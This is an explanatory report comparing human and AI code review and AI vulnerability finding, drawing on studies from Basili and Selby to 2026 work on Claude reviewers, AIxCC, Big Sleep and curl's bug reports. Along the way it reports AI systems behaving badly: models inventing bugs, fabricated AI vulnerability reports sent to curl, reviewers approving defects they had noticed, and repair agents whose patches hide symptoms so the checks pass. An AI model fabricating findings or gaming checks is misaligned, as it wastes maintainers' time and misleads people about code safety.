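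*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports eight replications with students, six of which included reading. Both kinds of testing did better than reading, but the scoring favoured the testers. They got credit for any test that could expose a fault, even if they didn't notice the wrong output, while readers had to report the fault. The same scoring would have reversed Basili and Selby's result for professionals. In that study, readers reported 5.1 faults per program and testers noticed about 3.9, but the testers' tests exposed 5.6.

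*Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments* (Runeson, Stefik and Andrews, 2014) compares three experiments in which students had about two hours to find nine faults in a program of around 200 lines.

| Experiment | Students | Faults found by reading | Faults found by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 2.4 of 9 | 3.3 of 9 |
| Second | 14 | 2.9 of 9 | 3.0 of 9 |
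| Third | 22 | 2.5 of 9 | 0.8 of 9 |

The second experiment was meant to repeat the first exactly, but the testers took much longer than the readers (152 minutes against 93), so the readers found more faults per hour. The third used other programs and somewhat different instructions. The testers did far worse in it, while the readers' score hardly changed.

The number of false alarms was of the same order of magnitude as the number of real finds. Many of the false alarms were vague guesses, and the students had nothing to lose by guessing. A reviewer at work has more reason not to guess, because a colleague has to answer every comment.

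These experiments don't settle whether reading or testing is better. *What do we know about defect detection methods* (2006), a survey of 12 earlier studies, also found the results somewhat inconclusive. It recommended inspections for requirements and designs and testing for code, but added that the methods might complement each other. The experiments agree more closely on how much a single reader misses, usually between half and three-quarters of the faults.

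Approval from a reviewer who misses half or more of the defects is weak evidence that a patch is correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patches contain one defect each, and a reviewer approves every patch in which they find nothing. If they find half the defects, they approve 900 patches, of which 100 (11%) are defective. If they find 30%, then 15% of the patches they approve are defective, compared with 20% without review.

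Adding reviewers helps if they find different defects. If each of four reviewers finds 30% of defects independently, together they find 76%. If they all find the same easy ones, together they find only 30%. The real figure is probably in between, since people who read the same code can miss the same defects, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers shared mistakes.

### What everyday review finds

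Most teams have replaced Fagan's meetings with lighter reviews, in which colleagues comment on a change through a shared tool. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied this practice at Microsoft. They surveyed 873 programmers and testers, 44% of whom named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only 78 (14%) of the 570 review comments they classified concerned defects. Most of those were about simple logic errors, and just five were about security. The largest group of comments, at 29%, suggested improvements such as using clearer names or removing unused code.

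Nobody knows how many defects the changes contained, so these figures can't be read as a detection rate. The sample may also understate how often reviewers point out defects. It included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out any reported bug that the programmer fixed without replying.

The interviews suggest why reviewers find few deep problems. Reviewers said the hardest part of reviewing was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which was usually deeper. Reviewers who don't understand a change can still comment on its formatting, and one senior developer had seen reviewers do this while missing security problems in the same code.

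Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at a software company and 23 by groups of students. About 75% of the findings did not affect the program's visible behavior. They were problems that would make the code harder to understand or change, such as an uninformative name or a function in the wrong place. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports the same 75:25 ratio among more than 1,400 changes made to code under review in two projects.

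Reviews can find a useful number of bugs even when most of their findings don't affect how the program works. In the company's nine reviews, about 20% of the 388 findings did, which is nearly 80 bugs, all in code that its author had already tried out.

False alarms are harder to define in everyday review because reviewers often disagree about what is acceptable. METR's maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of human patches that had already been merged. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite a study by Siy and Votta in which 22% of inspection findings were false alarms. In the open-source projects, developers discarded 7% to 35% of review comments, though some of the discarded comments may have been right.

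### Reading speed and the size of a change

Reviewers get tired, and Fagan found that most teams detected fewer errors after two hours. He advised holding at most two two-hour sessions a day. For individual reviewers, according to Entropic Thoughts, a blog that draws on the 2010 book *Making Software*, a similar rule is that in the first hour of the day's reviewing, a person finds about one defect every ten minutes, provided they read no more than about 50 lines in that time.

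That limit is 300 lines an hour, twice Fagan's rate for a meeting. Reviewing a 2,000-line patch would take nearly seven hours at the faster rate and more than 13 at Fagan's, or over three days of meetings. In the company that Mäntylä and Lassenius observed, a single task could change up to 5,000 lines, yet seven of the nine review meetings lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and 90 minutes is enough for only 225 lines at Fagan's rate. The reviewers had read the code beforehand, but they would have needed many hours to read the largest changes carefully.

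It is less certain that slowing down makes a given reviewer find more defects. Reviewers have to stop and write up the defects they find, so finding more may partly explain why they read slowly. In Basili and Selby's experiment, people who spent longer did not find more faults, and more experienced people found faults faster. These rates are safest to use as a warning about very fast reviews, since nobody can understand 2,000 unfamiliar lines in half an hour.

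### Whether reviewers notice vulnerabilities

Vulnerabilities are harder for a reviewer to find than most bugs, because they usually depend on inputs that the author did not consider.

In a 2013 study, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers found 2.3 on average, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that reviewers differed partly in how readily they reported a suspected problem.

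These developers knew they were looking for vulnerabilities, but ordinary reviewers usually don't. In a 2021 experiment, Larissa Braz and colleagues tested how much that matters. They asked 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review code that failed to check its input properly. They then told those who had missed the vulnerability that there was one, and many found it on a second look. But 60 people, 41% of the total, still could not find it. People found the vulnerability more easily when the code made the possible attack more visible.

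The second experiment, published in 2022, had 150 participants. Asking reviewers to focus on security increased their chance of finding a vulnerability about eightfold. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly change that chance, even when the checklist was tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code under review.

Many reviewers miss vulnerabilities they can recognise because they are looking for something else. A one-line instruction to look for vulnerabilities is an easy remedy. It doesn't help people who lack the knowledge to recognise the flaw, and it may lead to more false alarms. The participants were reviewing unfamiliar code for a study, so people who know a project well might do better.

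### Heartbleed

An expert reviewer missed Heartbleed, the OpenSSL bug that let attackers read servers' memory. The bug was in the heartbeat feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short piece of data and states its length, and the second sends the same data back. OpenSSL copied the stated number of bytes into its reply without checking how many had arrived. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory.

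Robin Seggelmann wrote the code, and Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's main developers, reviewed it and added it to the project at the end of 2011. Both overlooked the missing check. As with the /safedir function, every line looked reasonable, and a reviewer had to notice that one was missing. The feature also worked correctly for every message that stated its length accurately.

Engineers at the security company Codenomicon and Neel Mehta of Google found the bug independently in 2014. The engineers came across it while improving a testing tool, and Mehta found it by reading OpenSSL's code line by line in search of security flaws. Mehta's success fits the results of Braz and colleagues, since he was looking for vulnerabilities, whereas Henson was reviewing a new feature. But this is a single case, remembered because the review failed, so it doesn't show how many similar bugs OpenSSL's reviewers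 caught.

### Whether review is worth doing if it finds few bugs

Many developers would say that finding bugs is only one purpose of review. Nearly everyone Bacchelli and Bird interviewed also described review as a way to learn, and managers valued having more than one person who understood each part of the code. The evidence for these benefits is mostly self-reported. Only 12 of the 570 review comments were specifically about passing on knowledge, though people can learn a lot from reading a change without commenting on it.

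There is better evidence that maintainability is worth money. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe two experiments that compared pairs of programs with the same functions but different structures. In one, adding a feature to the worse-structured program took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. In the other, changes took 36% longer and fixes 28% longer. This extra time recurs with every change, so maintainability matters most for software that a team will develop for years and little for a script that someone will run once.

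Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, cite research in which components with a larger share of reviewed changes tended to need less fixing after release. That could be because review works, or because teams that review carefully also test carefully.

These are good reasons to review code, but they don't make an approval stronger evidence that the code is correct. Bacchelli and Bird warn against relying on this kind of review for quality assurance. A team that wants both benefits could let colleagues review changes as usual and separately ask someone who knows the code to look for vulnerabilities in the riskiest parts.

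The controlled experiments described above all used human-written code, so they don't show whether reviewers do better or worse with AI-written code. There is reason to expect worse, since a reviewer may trust a machine's work too readily (automation bias) and a strong model's mistakes are often close to correct code. But the argument that review spreads knowledge within a team is stronger for AI-written code, because the reviewer may be the first person to read it, whereas at least one person on the team already understands a change that a colleague wrote.

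## How well AI models find defects by reading code

A language model can review a small change in under a minute for about ten cents. The standard for comparison is not very high, since a single human reviewer usually misses between half and three-quarters of the faults in a program. But unlike most people, a model may also report faults that don't exist.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI tested both kinds of error with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the model to write critiques that would get high ratings.

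For comparison, other contractors reviewed the same kind of code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries.

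One published example is a request for a function that opens only files in /safedir. ChatGPT's answer used `startswith` on an absolute path, and CriticGPT pointed out that a similarly named directory or a symbolic link could defeat the check. It suggested `os.path.commonpath` or something more robust. `os.path.commonpath` also only compares text, so by itself it would fix the problem with similarly named directories but not the one with symbolic links.

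CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. Among the models tested, those that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own critiques. All of this code was short, and the reviewers never had to navigate a large project.

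### Claude models reviewing patches that had passed their tests

A reviewer is most useful if it catches what the tests have missed. In November 2026, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers could do this on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct, using the stricter SWE-ABS tests and a later check of every label.

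Three Anthropic models reviewed each patch: Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller, cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. They could read the issue and the whole code base, and write and run their own tests, but had no internet access. Their instructions were to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. Each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much a model reasons and uses tools before answering.

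| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
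| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

More effort reduced false acceptances in every model, and for Opus nearly all of the reduction came between low and medium effort. Opus skipped its reasoning step in 18 of the 90 low-effort reviews and approved the patch in all 18.

Suppose that 167 of 1,000 incoming patches are wrong, roughly the share of passing Django patches that the SWE-ABS tests reject. Without a reviewer, 83.3% of the patches a team merges are correct. Opus at medium effort would accept about 785 of the 833 correct patches and 79 of the 167 wrong ones, so 90.9% of the accepted patches would be correct. At high effort, the share would be 91.2%. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, a third of the patches it accepted at medium effort would still be wrong.

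Opus would also reject about 48 correct patches along with 88 wrong ones, so more than a third of its rejections would be false alarms. This estimate is rough because it is based on a sample of 35 correct patches, of which Opus rejected two. The true share of correct patches it would reject could plausibly be between 2% and 19%.

Some of the "wrong" patches may not have been wrong, which is the biggest doubt about these results. The SWE-ABS tests come from the official fix, which may do more than the issue asked for, as with Django's "Save as new" button. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checks. It answered yes for only six of the 55 patches and no for 32. Fourteen were unclear, and the other three had defects that no test checked. Of the 23 patches left after removing those 32, Opus accepted 13 at low effort and 8 at high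 effort, but 23 patches are too few to establish that effort helps. Of the six clear cases, it accepted only one at medium or high effort. The real rate of false acceptance may therefore be well below 45%. But Opus was in effect judging whether its own misses were excusable, and no person checked its answers.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model had noticed the defect and described it in its comments, but approved the patch anyway. At high effort, Opus rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches but described the tested defect in 36. A team that reads the comments will therefore learn of more defects than one that reads only the verdict.

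Opus's training data probably also included many of the official fixes. Given only the text of an issue, Opus could reproduce every new line of the fix for 38 of 67 issues. But at high effort it accepted more of the wrong patches for those issues (57%) than for the others (31%). It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix, or those issues may have been harder.

Shen paid for the experiments and develops Trust My Bot, a product that has an AI model review each change before it goes through. The main finding, that no setting is a strong safeguard, does little to promote the product. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis for Opus before running the main experiment, but not for Sonnet and Haiku.

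### Detection on real pull requests

Some developers want AI to both write and review code with little or no human supervision, which they call a "lights-off" software factory. For this to be safe, the AI reviewer would have to find at least as many defects as a person does. It would also need to make different mistakes from the model that wrote the code, have information about what the code is for, and raise few enough false alarms that nobody has to screen them.

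The best evidence on detection comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people found the other half later. AI agents then reviewed the original pull requests without being told there was a bug.

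The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, described the bug in one of its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that the project's human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Each review cost about $3.

The agent found 72% of the bugs and human reviewers found 50%, but the human figure mostly reflects how the researchers built the benchmark. They took 500 bugs that reviewers had caught and 500 that reviewers had missed, and left out any that nobody ever found. It is also unclear how much a team would gain by using both. The agent and the reviewers together found 82.1% of the bugs, but expecting a team to match that assumes that people would review just as well with the AI's comments in front of them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received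 AI reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones.

The six large models in the study opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but described the bug correctly in only 56.2%. Across all ten models tested, agents spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. Large changes were harder for AI models to review, as they are for people. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) examined commercial AI reviewers on public pull requests. Their combined score for accuracy and coverage was nearly 28 points lower on changes of 1,000 or more lines than on changes of up to 50, almost entirely because the reviewers missed more issues.

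Other benchmarks give much lower figures. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), none of eight older models detected more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and the review tools in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) solved about 40% of the tasks. The difference is partly due to better models and partly due to what each benchmark counts as an issue. Human review comments include matters of taste, and a model that raises a different valid point gets no credit for it. Lists of known issues are also never complete. Zhang and colleagues report that each time experts reviewed the same 50 pull requests again, they found real issues that earlier reviews had missed. The detection rate on any such benchmark is therefore the share of known issues that a model finds, which may be higher than its share of all issues.

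### Independence from the author

A second AI reviewer, like a second human one, adds little if it misses the same defects as the first. In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus at medium effort stopped 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort stopped 27. They stopped 22 of the same patches, compared with about 14 expected if their successes were independent. Together they let through 21 of the 55, whereas independent reviewers would have let through about 13. Some of this overlap arises because certain faults are hard for everyone, as with Knight and Leveson's students, and some may arise because the disputed patches were acceptable.

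A model reviewing its own code might repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested this on 262 cases in which a model had modernised a piece of code and accidentally changed what it did. When asked whether the new code behaved like the old, the models wrongly approved 31.7% of their own errors. The rate varied widely between models, with five missing almost none of their errors and five missing between 20% and 100%. How often a model made such errors did not predict how well it recognised them.

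*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by a different company's model. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 contest problems. A reviewer then read each program without running it and returned either the same program or a corrected one.

| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
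|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed many of its own mistakes, so self-review can work, but the final result depended mostly on which model did the reviewing. Claude's reviews led to 104 or 106 passes and GPT-5.5's to 96 or 98, whichever model had written the programs. The reviewers may in effect have been solving the problem again. If so, a team would do better to have the stronger model write the program, since Claude alone got 106 passes at about half the cost of having it review GPT-5.5's work.

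*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found some benefit from mixing models. The test used 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. One review by the author model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the author model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence. Song's records for the author model's reviews are also incomplete. Yang and colleagues found no benefit from mixing. Combining three reviews by the same OpenAI model caught 60.8% of bugs within five comments, compared with 59.8% for reviews by three different models.

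In *Autonomous Code Review*, Shakhabov (2026) had newer models from the same two companies review each other's patches for 12 real issues. In 40 completed runs, the review never changed whether a patch passed or failed. This is weak evidence, because the models received only the titles of nine of the issues. On present evidence, a team choosing an AI reviewer should give more weight to its capability than to whether it comes from a different company.

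### Knowledge of what the code is for

Two different models can miss the same defect if nothing they are given shows what the code should do. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that a reviewer with no specification can only check the code against itself. Three small experiments support this. Each used five short Python functions with one planted bug per function, and each model reviewed every function five times.

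In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error, and Claude found all of them every time. In the second, each bug broke a convention in a field such as insurance or aviation maintenance. Claude found three of these every time, apparently because the code contained clues, such as a year fixed at 365 days. It found a fourth in four out of five reviews. It never found the fifth, in which a function estimated interest rates by a sensible general method instead of the one bond markets use.

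The third experiment used four AI reviewers. One function calculated how much spare fuel an aircraft must carry, and its bug swapped the times for jet and piston engines. Gemini caught this in all five reviews, but Claude stated in all five that the swapped times matched the international rules. No reviewer ever caught a violation of a medical coding rule about which codes may be the main diagnosis.

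Five functions per experiment are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the argument. Tests written from the specifications caught every bug, which is unsurprising because they targeted those exact bugs. The results still show that a model's success can depend on whether the rule appears in the code or in its training data. A company's unpublished rules appear in neither, so the reviewer won't know them unless someone writes them down.

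Yang and colleagues found the same difficulty on a larger scale. When they repeated their test with 800 bugs from two private code bases at a large company, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of those from the open-source projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may have occurred because the models had seen the open-source projects, and perhaps their later fixes, during training.

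Written explanations can also mislead models. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the description and a comment in the code both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, and every model approved it. The models had the correct specification but took it as a statement of what the code did.

Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft that human reviewers don't automatically know what code is for either. Reviewers are hard to replace when they know the project or can ask the code's author in person.

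### False alarms without a person to screen them

Yang and colleagues' benchmark does not measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and the benchmark checks only whether one of them describes the known bug, so the others could be valuable or worthless.

Zhang and colleagues had experts judge 150 comments by commercial AI reviewers, and 60.7% identified a real issue. They also found that developers acted on an average of 75.5% of the suggestions from Cubic, the highest rate of any tool they measured. Cubic's suggestions covered 46.6% of the issues that developers went on to fix. How often developers act on suggestions is an imperfect measure, because they may ignore good advice or follow easy but pointless suggestions. Most of the researchers work for Martian, the company that runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose reviewers it ranks.

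A reviewer that comments less can avoid false alarms but will miss more defects. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to find every hidden issue can report so many spurious ones that the real ones are hard to pick out. The reviewer's instructions also affect this balance. The Claude models in Shen and colleagues' study were told to reject code only for defects that mattered, and they accepted too much. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models often made the opposite error, judging that correct code failed to meet its requirements. Some of those rejections may have been right, because part of the test material comes from HumanEval, which had some faulty reference solutions.

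A person can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds or minutes, but a coding agent in a lights-off factory would have to decide whether to act on it. It might damage working code, as GPT-5.5 did when it tried to correct 13 of Claude's programs that were already right. More than half of the merged pull requests in Zhang and colleagues' data already show no human activity after the AI's review, although someone may have read the comments and done nothing.

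Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports AI review without people only for narrow, low-stakes changes. Models are improving quickly, so this limit will probably change. A team can find the limit for its own code by repeating their method of collecting bugs from the project's history and checking how many an AI reviewer finds in the changes that introduced them. The team should also count false alarms.

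## Vulnerability reports: when a finding can be reproduced

A false alarm from an AI reviewer wastes the time of the person who has to check it. Checking is much faster if the reviewer supplies an input that makes the program fail, because anyone can run the program on that input and see what happens. Security researchers call such an input, together with any code needed to run it, a reproducer or proof of concept.

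### Showing insecurity and showing security

As with other defects, one input (or a few, for some information leaks) is enough to prove a program insecure, no matter who found it or how long they took. A formal proof can show that a program is secure, which no run can do, but it covers only the requirements in its specification, and few programs have one.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program contains a serious flaw, and a search would find the flaw 60% of the time. Finding the flaw raises the probability that it exists from 50% to 100%, while finding nothing lowers it only to 29% (0.2/0.7).

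### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours on real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system could earn points for a "proof of vulnerability", an input that triggers abnormal behaviour such as a crash. A patch earned more points.

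According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. Zhang and colleagues count only 63 planted flaws, perhaps because they leave out five projects that did not count towards the score. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. The organisers first announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

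For most teams, more than 80% of the submitted inputs were valid, though for one team only 62% were. The organisers could check an input by running it, but a single run was not always enough, because one flaw caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default, but systems that ran theirs only once discarded valid ones.

The competition also included 13 warnings from static analysers, eight real and five false, which came without a failing input. Three teams mainly tried to match each warning to an input that had already caused a failure. A match could confirm a warning, but the lack of one did not show it was false, so these teams had no way to reject the five false warnings. One of these teams matched two of the false warnings to unrelated failures. Two other teams relied mainly on a language model's judgement and classified ten and nine of the 13 warnings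 correctly.

### Big Sleep and Chrome

Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, introduced in November 2024. By summer 2025, it had found multiple vulnerabilities in real software, according to a Google update that Techzine describes. A Google spokesperson quoted by Dataconomy (2025) said that the agent had found and reproduced each vulnerability by itself, and that a human expert had checked it before Google reported it. Google's reports do not show how often the agent was wrong, since the experts would have removed its mistakes.

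Google's threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, but could not identify the flaw. Big Sleep found it, and SecurityWeek reports that SQLite's developers fixed it in late June 2025. Google Cloud describes this as probably the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an imminent attack.

In early 2026 Google built another agent system, based on its Gemini models, to search the code of its Chrome browser. Two releases then fixed 1,072 security defects, more than the previous 23 major releases combined, according to SecurityWeek. One flaw had been in the browser for 13 years. Because Google owns the code, it also pays for checking and fixing what the search finds.

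### Anthropic's reports to open-source projects

Other projects' maintainers have to deal with findings from a search they did not run. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source code. A dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

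| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after the review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms reproduce each issue, decide whether it is real and judge how serious it is. They confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. The rate may be lower among the roughly 31,600 candidates the firms have not reviewed, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings.

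Maintainers have fixed 12% of the 5,087 reported findings. Anthropic notes that fixes take time, and says human review is the step that limits how many findings it can report. It took on that review for 1,862 of the findings. Maintainers check the other 3,225 themselves, though some had asked for unreviewed findings.

Outsiders have questioned these figures. Writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The ledger then listed 245 findings as withdrawn and 202 as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. A withdrawn finding may not have been false, but 245 seems high given a confirmation rate above 90%. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Eighteen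 of the flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds them to give maintainers time to fix the flaws. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm that the details have not changed. Until then, only people who are allowed to run the reproducer can use it to check a finding.

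### curl's bug reports

curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations, as its founder Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*, estimates. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported vulnerabilities. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

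Many of the false reports came from language models. One described in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) named a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that did not happen. Such reports took little effort to produce, but Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) says that checking one could take curl's seven-person security team from hours to several days. When 15% of reports were real, the team had to read about seven to find one vulnerability, and when the rate fell to 5%, it had to read 20. If each report took three hours, the time needed to find one vulnerability rose from 20 hours to 60.

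curl ended the payments on 31 January 2026, and the number of reports dropped at first. Then they came back, and they were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that made-up reports have practically disappeared since the spring, although every report in recent months involved AI to some extent. Many now include good reproducers. It is hard to separate the effect of ending the payments from that of better models, because both changes happened within a few months.

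Better reports did not reduce the team's work. The team can close a fabricated report once it has shown that the report is false, but after a real one it still has to decide whether the bug is a vulnerability, find out when it entered the code, write a fix and publish an explanation. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026) mentions about ten a day during one stretch in October. The team then decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the main maintainers were overloaded and that this would let other people help.

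In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos scanned curl and sent its team a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026).

| Batch | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
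|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

In the November batch, 41 of the 45 claims (91%) identified a real problem, close to the 94.2% that the outside firms confirmed, but the team judged only 11% to be vulnerabilities. These figures are compatible because a reproducer shows what a program does, and someone still has to decide whether that violates its security requirements. The three false positives in May, for example, were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The 11% is also low partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and curl is so heavily tested that few serious flaws may be left.

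One of the November claims had the problem backwards. Its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

### From a crash to an attack

A crash proves that a program has a bug, but attackers may be unable to exploit it. Building a working attack proves that they can. If the attempt fails, a more skilled attacker might still succeed. Maintainers therefore often have to estimate how dangerous a bug is, and can reasonably fix it without finding out.

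In October 2026 the curl project fixed a use-after-free that Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, ranks among curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The report came with a complete software environment so the team could reproduce the problem. A demonstration showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on the victim's machine, but *Daniel's week* of 16 October adds that this would take a long series of bad luck.

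### Checking the fix

A reproducer also gives developers a test for their fix, because the input should no longer cause the failure. A fix that passes this test is plausible, but it may block only that input or break something else.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, nearly all the systems checked that a patched program compiled, no longer failed on the known input, and passed the project's own tests. The organisers then tried each patch against the failing inputs from every team. Zhang and colleagues later ran two simpler repair agents on the planted flaws and had experts examine the patches that passed all the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 results from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of 57 from the other agent.

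Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times a loop could repeat without correcting the mistake that made it endless. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another removed an instruction that released memory, so the program used more and more of it.

The two highest-scoring teams did better, but about 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong. The more accurate teams tested each patch on several failing inputs, fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes, or asked a language model to look for weaknesses in the patch. These measures may have helped, though the teams differed in many other ways.

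curl's team works out a first patch together with the person who reported the flaw, partly to make sure that everyone has understood it. Some of the patches that came with the November findings were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to read a long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the findings arrived, 11 of the 41 real problems were still open.

### When a search finds nothing

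The Mythos report in May stated that the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl and that it had covered HTTP/2, a protocol for loading web pages, among other areas. The use-after-free that curl fixed in October was in its HTTP/2 code. Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026) gives the affected versions as 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, so the flaw was already there when Mythos scanned the code. Anthropic itself later found and reported it, according to *Daniel's week* of 14 November.

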